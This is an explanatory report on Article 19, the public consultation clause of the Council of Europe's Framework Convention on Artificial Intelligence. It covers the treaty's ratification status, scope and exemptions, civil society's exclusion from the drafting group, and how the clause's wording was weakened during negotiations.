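# Public consultation on AI under Article 19 of the Council of Europe AI Convention

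## The Convention and where Article 19 fits

Article 19 is the public consultation clause of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention), a treaty about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law that opened for signature in September 2024. In the certified text (Council of Europe, 2024), the article is one sentence. It requires each Party, meaning a state or the European Union once the treaty is in force for it, to "seek to ensure" that "important questions raised in relation to artificial intelligence systems" are "duly considered through public discussion and multistakeholder consultation". The duty applies "as appropriate", and the debate should take into account "social, economic, legal, ethical, environmental and other relevant implications".

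Under Article 19, a government must try to have important questions about AI debated in public and put to groups with a stake in them, such as companies, academics, civil society organisations and human rights institutions. The article does not prescribe a method or timetable, or give individuals a right to be consulted.

No government owes this duty yet. The Convention needs five ratifications before it takes effect, and by late November 2026 it had two.

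### The organisation and the type of treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states. Ten European states founded it in 1949, and it is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and the court that applies it. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU states are also members. The EU can legislate directly for its members, whereas the Council of Europe works mainly by drafting treaties that each state decides whether to join.

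Some of those treaties extend well beyond Europe, and the drafters meant this one to do the same. Eleven non-member states took part in the negotiations, which the Council's Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) conducted from 2022 to 2024. Seven were from the Americas (Canada, the United States, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and the others were Australia, Japan, Israel and the Holy See. These eleven states, the Council's members and the EU may all sign the Convention. Other countries can join only after it enters into force, and only if they receive an invitation that every existing Party has agreed to.

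A framework convention has the same legal force as any other treaty. The Council of Europe's glossary of treaty terms groups framework conventions with charters, codes and agreements, all of them treaties as defined by the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Framework conventions differ in how much they leave open. The AI Convention's preamble refers to its "framework character" and allows for further instruments on specific issues. Article 1 requires Parties to "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a state may rely on its existing laws and procedures if they are suitable. Article 19 is loosely worded even by this standard, but it is still binding, and a state can't opt out of it on joining. The only reservation the Convention permits allows federal states to limit their obligations to fit the division of powers between the central government and the constituent states or provinces.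 Even then, the Convention applies in full to the central government.

The Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024) is the treaty's official commentary. It goes through the text article by article and gives the drafters' reasons. Every new Council of Europe treaty since 1965 has had such a report. The Explanatory Report states at the outset that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, "although it may facilitate the understanding" of the provisions. This limited legal status matters more for Article 19 than for most of the Convention, because nearly all the practical detail is in the report's three paragraphs on the article, including the examples of who should take part and what methods a state might use. A government would not breach the Convention merely by passing over one of those suggestions, but a critic could still cite the passage as evidence of what the drafters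 had in mind.

### Signature, ratification and entry into force

The Committee of Ministers, where the member states' foreign ministers or their deputies take the Council's decisions, adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024. Adoption fixed the wording but did not bind anyone. The Convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and ten parties signed that day: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU.

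Signing a treaty expresses an intention to join it. A state that has only signed the AI Convention doesn't have to carry out its obligations, including those in Article 19. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, however, it must not defeat the AI Convention's object and purpose unless it has made clear that it will not become a Party. A state gives its definitive consent to be bound later, by ratifying. It usually has to complete a domestic process first, often a vote in parliament, and many signatories to treaties never do.

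A state becomes a Party only once it has ratified the Convention and the Convention is in force. For the Convention to enter into force, Article 30 requires ratification by five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. It then takes effect on the first day of the month following the end of a three-month period. If the decisive ratification came on 10 February 2027, the three months would end on 10 May and the Convention would enter into force on 1 June. For a signatory that ratifies later, the Convention takes effect after a waiting period calculated in the same way from the date of its own ratification.

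The Convention had 21 signatories and one ratification on 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch government's public treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The signatories were 15 Council of Europe member states, five non-member states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and the EU. Albania signed most recently, on 15 June 2026. The one ratification was the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced from a ministerial session in Chișinău on 15 May.

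On 28 October, five days after the database's date, Bosnia and Herzegovina became the second to ratify the Convention, according to the Council of Europe's monthly list of treaty actions, *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The country had signed less than eleven months earlier. The November list, as it stood late that month, contained nothing further on the Convention.

The Convention needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from Council of Europe member states. Of the ratifications so far, only Bosnia and Herzegovina's counts towards the member-state requirement, because the EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification also counts as only one, however many countries it covers. If Canada, Japan and the United States all ratified, the total would reach five, but the Convention would still not be in force because only one of the five would be a member state.

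The pool of likely candidates is fairly small. No EU country has signed in its own name. Unless one does, or another member state signs, the two missing member-state ratifications have to come from the 14 member states that have signed and not yet ratified:

- Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Georgia and Iceland
- Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Norway
- San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom

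If the last of three suitable ratifications came in December 2026, the Convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027. The EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina have consented to be bound by it, but their obligations begin only when it enters into force. Any public consultation on AI that a government holds before then is either preparation or something it would have done anyway.

### Which AI the Convention covers

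Article 2 of the Convention defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out, from the input it receives, how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The drafters took this from the definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) revised in November 2023. The definition covers chatbots, credit-scoring models, face recognition and many other systems, but not simpler software that only executes rules written by people.

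Article 3 limits the Convention to activities that are part of an AI system's "lifecycle" and could harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The lifecycle runs from planning and design through data collection, development, testing and use to the system's retirement. A Party's obligations for an activity depend mostly on who carries it out.

The firmest rule is for the public sector, where a Party must apply the Convention to what public authorities do with AI and to what private actors do with it on their behalf. In the Explanatory Report, "public authority" includes national, regional and municipal bodies, independent public entities, supranational bodies and private persons exercising official powers. If a city hires a company to run software that ranks welfare claims, the Convention covers the company's work under that contract as it would the city's own.

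The obligation is less strict for all other private activity, such as a bank's lending model or a shop's recommendation system. Each Party must "address risks and impacts" from private actors in a way that fits the Convention's object and purpose, but it can either apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to them or take "other appropriate measures". It must formally declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change the declaration at any time. Norway, for example, has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second.

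It is debatable how much the second course requires. According to the Explanatory Report, the obligation is binding whichever option a Party picks, and acknowledging the risks isn't enough to meet it. But the same passage allows administrative and even voluntary measures instead of new legislation. The drafters expected Parties taking this route to develop their approach as their regulation of the private sector evolves, but set no deadline.

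This choice affects Article 19 because the article is in Chapter VI. If a Party applies Chapters II to VI to private actors, its consultation duty covers important questions about commercial AI. A Party that opts for other measures could argue that it only has to consult about AI used by or for the state. The Convention's structure gives this argument some support, but the wording of Article 19 fits it less well, because it refers to AI systems in general and places the duty on the Party, not on the company. A government can consult the public about hiring software, for example, without requiring anything of the firm that sells it. Neither the Convention nor the Explanatory Report settles the question, which matters because a public debate on AI that left out private products would miss most of the AI that people use.

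### The three exemptions

Article 3 also takes three areas wholly or partly out of the Convention, each in a different way.

A Party "shall not be required" to apply the Convention to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, but it may choose to. The exemption covers activities by both state agencies and private firms. These activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions and processes. According to the Explanatory Report, the Convention covers ordinary police work when national security is not at stake, as well as the non-security uses of "dual use" systems. An intelligence service's use of a face recognition tool against foreign spies may therefore be exempt, but using the same tool in a shoplifting investigation is not.

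Matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope of this Convention". The drafters borrowed this phrase from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work. Other international law still applies to military AI, but the Convention gives nobody a basis for demanding a public consultation on autonomous weapons, which many people would consider one of the most important questions about AI.

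The Convention does not apply to research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar work could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory's experiments with an unreleased model on its own machines are normally exempt, but a trial of the same model on real benefit claimants would normally be covered, because it could affect their rights. The exemption is largely temporary, since once a system is available for use, its design and development should in principle comply with the Convention too.

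The research exemption fits a little awkwardly with Article 19. The Explanatory Report encourages greater public awareness of questions including those "applicable to the early stages of design", which is when a system is most likely to be exempt. The two can be reconciled if the public discussion is about a kind of AI rather than one developer's unfinished product. For example, a country can debate whether schools should use emotion recognition before any supplier has a version ready to sell. All three exemptions limit only what the Convention requires, so a government can still choose to consult more widely.

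### Article 19 within Chapter VI

The Convention's substantive chapters cover general obligations (Chapter II), principles such as transparency and privacy (Chapter III), remedies for people whose rights have been violated (Chapter IV), and the management of risks (Chapter V). Article 19 is in Chapter VI, "Implementation of the Convention". The other articles in that chapter prohibit discrimination in implementing the treaty, require attention to the needs of children and people with disabilities, promote digital skills, and protect existing rights and any stronger safeguards a country already has. Public consultation is therefore part of how a Party should implement the Convention, and not one of the Chapter IV protections that a person affected by an AI system could invoke, such as the possibility of lodging a complaint.

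Article 16, in Chapter V, is narrower than Article 19 but easy to confuse with it. It requires measures for managing the risks of AI systems to consider, "where appropriate", the perspectives of relevant stakeholders, in particular people whose rights may be affected. In practice, this could mean asking tenants about a tool that screens rental applications. Article 19 covers questions for society at large, such as whether landlords should use such tools at all.

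Articles 16 and 19 are most closely linked on prohibitions. Article 16 obliges each Party to assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or some other measure for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The article does not mention consulting anyone about a ban, but the Explanatory Report notes "the importance of public consultations" when a Party discusses such measures. A possible ban is therefore one of the few specific subjects the drafters singled out for public consultation.

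## Civil society's part in the negotiations, 2022–2024

Civil society organisations took part in negotiating the Convention as observers. They could attend the CAI's full meetings, speak and propose wording, but not vote, and governments kept them out of the smaller group that negotiated the text from January 2023. Governments were therefore arguing about how much consultation to accept in their own negotiations while they drafted the Convention's duty to consult the public.

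### What an observer could do

The Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), which did the preparatory work for the treaty from 2019 to 2021, was the more open of the two committees. The Council of Europe's *CAHAI Composition* (2022) lists 26 internet companies and 17 human rights, civil society and academic organisations alongside the member states, observer states and international bodies. CAHAI's terms of reference gave none of these companies and organisations a vote. According to Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), which draws on interviews about the negotiations, they could speak, comment in writing and join working groups. Three members of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group with observer status, recalled in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) that civil society had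 taken part in every CAHAI meeting.

Civil society organisations took part in the discussions but did not get the result they wanted. In AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Statement ahead of negotiations on legal framework on AI*, organisations that had followed CAHAI for two years said they feared that its final recommendations did not fully protect human rights.

The CAI took over in January 2022. Its terms of reference, set out in the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), required it to base its work on "an inclusive consultation process" and, "where relevant", to help strengthen "the role and meaningful participation of civil society in its work". They did not define meaningful participation or mention a drafting group. They listed 21 organisations that had been CAHAI observers and could continue without reapplying, including Access Now, Human Rights Watch and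 the International Chamber of Commerce.

Any other organisation had to apply to the Council's Secretary General. Under the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021), the committee then had to decide unanimously whether to admit it. If the committee was not unanimous, two-thirds of its members could refer the application to the Committee of Ministers, which could admit the organisation by a two-thirds majority. In practice, candidates presented themselves at a plenary. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) shows that only the heads of member-state delegations attended the hearing in September 2022, after which the CAI admitted Fair Trials and the 5Rights Foundation. It admitted four more organisations in January 2023 and five in October 2023.

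Hoxtell argues that this procedure probably limited representation. The CAI accepted all 11 candidates it heard at those three meetings, so if the procedure had this effect, it must have discouraged organisations from applying or stopped them before a hearing. Travel costs, which observers paid themselves, may also have limited representation.

Once admitted, observers could attend and speak at the plenary, which was closed to the public. The committee rules entitled them to receive documents on the same basis as members. Observers could also propose text, but the committee could vote on their proposals only if a member sponsored them.

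Lacking a vote was a limited disadvantage for civil society groups, because under the rules ad hoc committees such as the CAI vote only on procedure. On substance they seek unanimity and, failing that, make a majority recommendation that records the dissent. Member states, unlike observers, could therefore hold up a text by objecting. The United States, Canada, Japan and the EU were among the most influential negotiators, and they had no vote either. But unlike human rights groups, they could sign the treaty, and this became the requirement for joining the drafting group.

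### How the drafting group was closed

The CAI set up the drafting group at its second plenary, in September 2022, although the dispute about it peaked in January 2023. The Council of Europe's list of decisions, dated 23 September 2022, records that the group would be "composed of potential Parties" and would report to the plenary. The list doesn't identify who proposed this arrangement.

*Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) on the January meeting, says that the United States made the proposal in September and that Canada and the United Kingdom spoke in support. ICC adds that the committee never formally approved the proposal by consensus, though the minutes presented it as approved. The news outlet Euractiv reported much the same in January 2023. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial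 Intelligence* quotes Euractiv's anonymous sources as also saying that the United States had pressured the Council's secretariat, which wanted an American signature on the treaty.

The evidence for the American proposal is fairly good, since an observer organisation and a news outlet both reported it. It is harder to say whether the September decision was irregular. The list of decisions is dated the last day of the meeting, and its final item is the committee's adoption of the list, which suggests that the delegates had a chance to object. But in January the CAI approved the full report of the September meeting "as amended", without recording what had changed.

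Whatever happened in September, the member states confirmed the arrangement in January. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) for that plenary describes a letter of complaint from AlgorithmWatch, CAIDP, Fair Trials, Homo Digitalis, the Istanbul Bar Association and the Conference of INGOs, which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council. They asked to join the drafting group or at least to observe its meetings. Four member-state delegations supported closer observation. ICC names Slovenia and Austria among the states that supported stakeholders, and says opinion shifted when the United Kingdom and the EU suggested upholding the decision. The other countries then agreed.

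Reopening the question would have been difficult in any case. Under the Council of Europe's committee rules, a member must ask to re-examine a decision, and two-thirds of the votes cast must support the request. Only four of the 46 delegations were sympathetic, far short of that threshold.

The Verfassungsblog article said that the CAI had closed the process "at the urging of non-Member States". The idea did come from non-member states, but the article understates the member states' responsibility. The United Kingdom is a member state, the EU speaks for 27 others, and only member states could vote to keep or change the arrangement.

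### The reasons given

The CAI's Chair, the Swiss diplomat Thomas Schneider, defended the decision. According to the Council of Europe's January report, he said that the organisation normally involved many stakeholders in treaty negotiations, but that this did not mean opening every step to everyone. He also pointed out that civil society, academics and industry had already shaped CAHAI's work, which the first draft of the treaty drew on.

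Other accounts give a more practical motive. Euractiv, again as quoted by Statewatch, said that the United States wanted to stop countries' positions from becoming public. Government officials told Hoxtell that a states-only group would work faster and, after leaks had complicated the talks, would let delegates speak more frankly. Statewatch itself published a leaked copy of the restricted first draft, known as the zero draft, along with comments on it from governments, companies and civil society groups.

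These reasons would justify some private sessions. They are a weaker answer to the observers' fallback request to watch without speaking, which would not have slowed the drafting. Silent observers could still have leaked information, but the January report doesn't record the Chair raising that concern, or any discussion of a compromise such as admitting a few observers under a duty of confidentiality.

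### Who was outside the group

The rule excluded every non-state observer, including companies and business associations. It also excluded Council of Europe bodies that could not sign a treaty. One of these, the Conference of INGOs, resented the exclusion especially because it took part in the CAI as a Council body, not as an outside observer. In January its representative reminded the plenary of this special status.

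The rule did not exclude any member state, because all 46 could sign. Some wording from the period can suggest otherwise. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) for October mentions "Delegations which are not represented in the Drafting Group", but the January report had used "Delegations" for observers as well as governments. In a July 2023 statement, civil society groups complained that the negotiators had excluded "Council of Europe member participants", which most likely means bodies such as the Conference of INGOs. Neither the October report nor the statement names a member state that was refused entry.

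The observers who remained in the plenary were a mixed group. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* for January 2023 and the one for October 2023 show which organisations had a seat and which of them sent anyone.

| Type of organisation | January: listed | January: attended | October: listed | October: attended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet companies and industry associations | 24 | 7 | 24 | 2 |
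| Civil society, professional, academic and other bodies | 22 | 14 | 28 | 19 |
| Candidates for observer status | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

(The table leaves out a few bodies that the lists put under a separate heading, such as the European network of national human rights institutions.)

A single total for "observers" would therefore be a poor measure of civil society's participation. In October, 24 of the organisations with a seat, almost half, were in the industry category, and 22 of those did not attend. The second row also mixes civil society with other organisations. In October it included the International Chamber of Commerce, four lawyers' associations and a French public research institute, as well as groups such as Fair Trials and AlgorithmWatch.

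Hoxtell found that companies said little in the negotiations because they realised early on that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for them, and that their attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft.

### Objections and official replies

Seven organisations published a joint statement on 28 January 2023, about two weeks after the plenary. Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023) noted that the signatories were not part of the drafting group, but mostly addressed the treaty's content. The signatories wanted the treaty to cover the public and private sectors and national security, prohibit AI systems that posed an unacceptable risk to human rights, and make impact assessments mandatory for public bodies. On procedure, they cited a judgment the EU's Court of Justice had given that week on the transparency of committee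 meetings, but accepted that it did not bind the Council of Europe.

The "black box" article in Verfassungsblog had appeared four days earlier and went further on procedure. It argued that closed drafting conflicted with the CAI's terms of reference and with the Council's own record. In its view, the CAI had followed the precedent of the 2001 Cybercrime Convention, which governments had drafted largely as an instrument of police cooperation. It presented the modernisation of the Council's data protection convention, where civil society had been "welcome at the table", as the better model for a human rights treaty on AI.

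By the summer, civil society's criticism had sharpened. Eleven organisations signed Digitale Gesellschaft's *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI* (2023) on 4 July. They said they "deeply regret" their exclusion from both the formal and the informal meetings of the drafting group, which they called contrary to the CAI's terms of reference. They quoted those terms without the qualifier "where relevant", which weakens their legal argument. A committee that lets civil society speak and comment can say it has provided for participation, but whether that participation was "meaningful" depends on how the arrangement worked.

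On paper, it was reasonably generous. The Council of Europe's January report sets out the procedure that the CAI endorsed:

1. A plenary meets before each drafting group session, and anyone present can comment or propose text.
2. The drafting group negotiates in private.
3. Within a few days, everyone in the plenary receives the proposed text and the reasons for the changes.
4. They can comment again, up to and during the next plenary.

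Civil society had a larger part in the negotiations than some early press coverage suggested. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process*, summarising Euractiv, said that civil society organisations would not see the final text before the plenary adopted it.

The negotiators published two working drafts, one in early 2023 and one that July. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation with observer status, used only public documents to write a detailed critique, *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023). After the negotiators finished their work in March 2024, however, Lamont noted in *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* (2024) that the final text was not yet public.

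The CAI made further adjustments in autumn 2023. On 4 October, the Chair and the Bureau, the CAI's steering body, met the delegations outside the drafting group. The Chair reported on two informal sessions the group had held in July and September, and answered questions. At the October plenary, the Council of Europe recorded comments on nearly every part of the first four chapters, including proposals for whistle-blower protection and public registers of high-risk AI systems. The plenary instructed the drafting group to take them into account. The organisers scheduled December's drafting session before the plenary, saying this would help the excluded delegations make themselves heard.

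Hoxtell's interviews suggest that the system worked less well than it looked. The drafting group's documents were classified, so observer organisations could not freely consult their members before commenting. Deadlines were short, and organisations often repeated their written comments aloud in the plenary to make sure governments acknowledged them. Observers could see and object to what the drafting group had produced, but they were absent when governments traded one provision against another.

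### What became of the observers' demands

Government officials told Hoxtell that civil society's arguments affected negotiating positions and some of the final language. That is evidence of influence, but officials who had kept civil society out of the drafting had some reason to say so. The treaty partly reflects the observers' main demands.

Civil society observers wanted the Convention to cover public and private uses of AI equally. About 50 organisations repeated the demand in early 2024 in the *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* from ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation whose name is unrelated to the treaty's Article 19. The demand was not met, because the Convention lets Parties choose how to address private companies.

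The final text did give the observers part of what they had asked for. According to Statewatch, the zero draft applied only to AI systems operated by the public sector, whereas the final text requires every Party to address private-sector risks in some way and to declare how. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, refused any binding rules for companies, but the EU, like the observers, wanted private companies covered. Hoxtell attributes the declaration requirement to the European Commission. The final wording is therefore not evidence of whether the observers or the EU secured the change.

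The same caution applies to industry. SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts* describes a letter in which three American technology associations asked the US Secretary of State to oppose binding private-sector requirements. They were replying to a letter from CAIDP that asked for the reverse. The result was much closer to what the associations wanted. But Hoxtell traces the American position to the limits of the government's existing legal powers and the lack of AI legislation from Congress, which would have constrained American negotiators even without lobbying.

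In July 2023 the observers asked that the Convention not exempt national security or defence. It exempts both, so they did not get their main demand.

Civil society observers may have won the condition that exempt national security activities must still respect international law. Hoxtell calls this a victory for civil society, but the claim rests on a single interview. The United States had also argued for including national security, on the grounds that states which respect human rights should not excuse themselves from the rules. The European Commission had no mandate to agree, and the United States eventually gave way. The condition could have been a concession to the United States, to the observers or to both.

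Hoxtell also credits civil society with the duty in Article 16 to assess AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is doubtful that the 2023 campaign secured this duty, because Global Partners Digital found impact assessment requirements already in the draft published at the beginning of that year. Global Partners Digital also noted that many of the draft's elements came from CAHAI's final report. If civil society did help secure the duty, it probably did so in CAHAI, where observers could join the working groups.

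The official who spoke to Hoxtell about civil society's influence saw it mainly in the Explanatory Report, which now stresses, for example, the importance of environmental impact assessments. Governments could concede language there more easily because the report does not bind them.

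## What Article 19 requires and how its wording changed

Between June 2022 and March 2024, negotiators widened the range of subjects covered by the consultation clause, now Article 19, but reduced what it demanded of governments. As with other parts of the Convention, some of what they cut from the treaty reappeared as advice in the Explanatory Report. The final article requires governments only to make an effort to consult the public. A government that did nothing would probably breach it, but it would be hard to prove that a government had done too little.

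### A duty to try

"Shall" makes Article 19 an obligation, and "seek to ensure" limits that obligation to an attempt. Lawyers call this a duty of means, which a state fulfils by making a proper effort, as opposed to a duty of result, which it fulfils only by bringing about a particular outcome. Article 26, by contrast, says that each Party "shall establish or designate" a mechanism to oversee compliance, so a Party without one is in breach however hard it tried. Under Article 19, a government that published its plans for AI in hospitals, invited comments and held open meetings would have met its obligation even if hardly anyone took part.

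In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova (2025) finds it confusing that the Explanatory Report calls Article 4, the general duty to protect human rights, "an obligation of result and not an obligation of means". If the result is the absence of harm, the label doesn't fit human rights law, which doesn't treat every harm as a breach. Whether a state is in breach depends on what it knew, whether action would have made a difference and what it was reasonable to expect. If the result is only that the state regulates, the label fits but gives little guidance on what the regulation should contain.

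The difficulty Stoyanova describes in another context also arises under Article 19. An outsider can easily check whether a government held any consultation, but has to judge what was reasonable to decide whether it tried hard enough to have a question "duly considered".

Judging by the verbs used elsewhere in the treaty, Article 19 is weaker than a guarantee but stronger than an invitation (Council of Europe, 2024). Under Article 15, a Party "shall ensure" procedural safeguards for people whose rights an AI system significantly affects, but only "shall seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Article 13 is weaker still, since each Party "is called upon" to enable controlled environments for testing AI.

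### Which questions, and what kind of debate

The Convention does not define "important questions", so each Party first decides which questions qualify. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report refers to "issues of broad social and political importance", which would include police use of live face recognition but not a town's choice of parking app. The questions need only arise "in relation to" AI systems, which is broad enough to cover AI's effects on jobs or electricity demand. The French text uses the slightly narrower *soulevées par* ("raised by"), but this would probably still cover both subjects.

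The article calls for both "public discussion and multistakeholder consultation". A closed round table of companies and charities would not be enough on its own, because the public has no part in it, nor would a televised debate, because it does not gather the views of the groups concerned.

"Duly considered" is less clear, because the article does not specify who considers the questions. A government could argue that the public has considered a question simply by discussing it. But "duly" implies attention in proportion to the question, and consulting people has little point unless somebody with the power to decide looks at the answers. The French *dûment examinées* is just as ambiguous.

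The list of implications at the end of Article 19, from social to environmental, affects how broadly a government should frame its questions. If a government consulted the public on AI tutors in schools and asked only about data protection law, it would leave out most of the list.

### "As appropriate" and "le cas échéant"

The most important qualifier is "as appropriate". Read narrowly, it lets a government choose only how to consult, for instance by survey or citizens' jury. A broader reading also lets the government choose whether to consult.

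The English word order gives some support to the narrow reading. In Article 19, "as appropriate" comes next to "duly considered", not "shall seek". Under Article 12, by contrast, each Party "shall take, as appropriate, measures" to promote reliability, so the phrase qualifies the duty itself.

The French text, by contrast, uses *le cas échéant*, which usually means "where applicable" or "if need be" and so suggests a condition. The two languages are equally authentic. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that they mean the same thing and, if a difference remains, adopts the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's purpose.

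However, the French phrase is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the French text of Article 16 uses *le cas échéant* for both "as appropriate" and "where appropriate". It looks like a stock translation rather than a decision to make Article 19 conditional. The translators did have alternatives, though. In Article 15, they translated "as appropriate for the context" as *en fonction du contexte* ("depending on the context").

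According to the Explanatory Report, the phrase means that each Party decides the "topics, frequency and other modalities" for itself. Choosing topics involves more than choosing a method, because a government may decide that even an important question does not need a public consultation. But choosing a frequency assumes that consultations take place. The reading that best fits both languages and the Explanatory Report is that a Party may decline to consult on any given question but may not rule out consultation altogether.

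### How the wording changed

The clause began as one of ten principles in Article 5 of the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) placed it in a separate article that also covered digital literacy. By July, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had moved it from the chapter on principles to the chapter on implementation.

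The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) set out competing versions of the article, with unsettled wording in square brackets. In March 2024, negotiators finished the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), whose version of the article differs from the final one only by a hyphen.

| Date and article | Verb | Questions | "Appropriate" | Implications listed | Duty to weigh outcomes |
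| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022, Art. 5(9) | strive to ensure | fundamental | "appropriate public discussion" | social, economic, ethical, legal | none |
| January 2023, Art. 18(1) | strive to ensure | fundamental | "appropriate public discussion" | same four | none |
| July 2023, Art. 19 | strive to ensure | fundamental | "appropriate public discussion" | adds environmental | none |
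| December 2023, Art. 20 | strive to ensure | important | "as appropriate" | same five; one version adds "other relevant" | in brackets |
| March 2024, Art. 19 | seek to ensure | important | "as appropriate" | five, plus "other relevant" | none |
| Final text, Art. 19 | seek to ensure | important | "as appropriate" | five, plus "other relevant" | none |

The public record does not explain these changes, so the reasons for each one mostly have to be inferred. Stoyanova asked the CAI's Secretariat for the preparatory papers, and it replied in April 2025 that they were not publicly accessible. This was normal practice. In the 1960s, the Committee of Ministers refused a proposal to publish the preparatory papers of Council of Europe treaties.

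#### The likely model

The wording of the zero draft closely resembles Article 28 of the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's 1997 treaty on human rights and biomedicine. Under that article, Parties "shall see to it" that the "fundamental questions" raised by developments in biology and medicine are "the subject of appropriate public discussion" in the light of "relevant medical, social, economic, ethical and legal implications". The zero draft has the same list in the same order, without the word "medical". Borrowing is by far the most likely explanation, but this is an inference from the wording.

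If the AI clause was modelled on Article 28 of the Oviedo Convention, it was weaker from the start. Oviedo's "see to it" is close to a duty of result, whereas the zero draft's "strive to ensure" is a duty of effort. Article 28 also requires "appropriate consultation" on the possible application of new developments. The zero draft instead asked for multistakeholder consultation on the fundamental questions, without the explicit link to particular uses.

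#### Comments in September 2022

The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes comments on the clause from some governments, companies and other bodies. The most ambitious proposal came from the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI), which wanted Parties to "ensure" public discussion, not just strive for it, and to hold "meaningful and inclusive consultation" on the possible application of AI systems in every case. The consultation request follows the structure of the Oviedo article.

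The Council's committee on democracy and governance wanted more emphasis on enabling public debate and argued that this debate should not be limited to areas of significant risk. Microsoft welcomed the draft's support for stakeholder involvement and public deliberation and urged the negotiators to keep it.

In its comments, Japan listed 16 provisions that it considered too ambitious, including three of the ten principles in Article 5. It did not list the provision on public consultation, so it apparently found a duty to "strive" acceptable.

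The revised draft of January 2023 kept the clause word for word, without the firmer verb ENNHRI had wanted. ENNHRI had also proposed that all interested parties should enjoy "equal and fair access to public debate", and nearly the same sentence appeared as Article 10 of the January draft. Either the Chair took it from ENNHRI or both used an older text, perhaps one of CAHAI's. A shorter version remains in Article 5 of the treaty, which protects individuals' fair access to public debate.

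#### Wider in subject, weaker in force

In the July 2023 draft, the Chair added "environmental" to the list of implications, wording the CAI had not yet discussed. Drafts from January and December 2023 contained a separate article on preserving health and the environment, although in December the environmental part was in brackets. The negotiators left that article out of the treaty, so Article 19 is the only substantive article that mentions AI's environmental effects, and it requires governments only to seek a discussion of them.

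In December "fundamental" became "important", which widened the clause because many important questions are not fundamental. The March text widened it again by replacing questions raised by "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems with questions raised "in relation to" the systems.

The December draft also moved the word "appropriate", probably the most consequential change to the main sentence. In the earlier drafts it described the discussion, so a critic could object that a two-week online form was not an "appropriate public discussion" of predictive policing. The new phrase, "as appropriate", gives governments discretion, including over whether to hold a consultation at all.

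The same draft contained a second sentence, in brackets, under which each Party "shall take into due consideration the outcomes of these discussions and consultations" when making AI policy. It would have been the firmest part of the article, since it contained neither "strive" nor "as appropriate". A government could still have rejected what people told it, but it would have had to consider it first.

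Alongside this, the Council of Europe's Secretariat offered a shorter alternative, at the CAI's request, without the duty on outcomes. In this version, important questions were to be "duly considered through" discussion and consultation. The Secretariat may have been trying to keep part of the bracketed sentence, but its wording applied "due consideration" to the questions instead of the outcomes. The final text closely follows the Secretariat's version, except that it omits a reference to "emerging" questions and replaces "strive" with "seek".

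The change of verb probably matters least. "Strive" suggests a harder effort than "seek", but the December draft already used "seek to ensure" in its article on democratic processes, so the negotiators may have changed it only to make the language consistent.

Drafts can help to interpret a treaty when its text is ambiguous. The drafts of Article 19 weaken the argument that "duly considered" obliges a government to use the results of a consultation, because the negotiators had a draft rule explicitly requiring this and left it out. They may have thought the shorter wording covered the point, but the published drafts do not show this.

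### What the Explanatory Report restores

Paragraphs 119 to 121 of the Explanatory Report deal with Article 19. Paragraph 119 gives the article's purpose, which is to "prompt" Parties to foster civic engagement, to help individuals and experts join public discussion, and to raise awareness of "fundamental and emerging questions". The negotiators had removed both adjectives from the treaty's wording.

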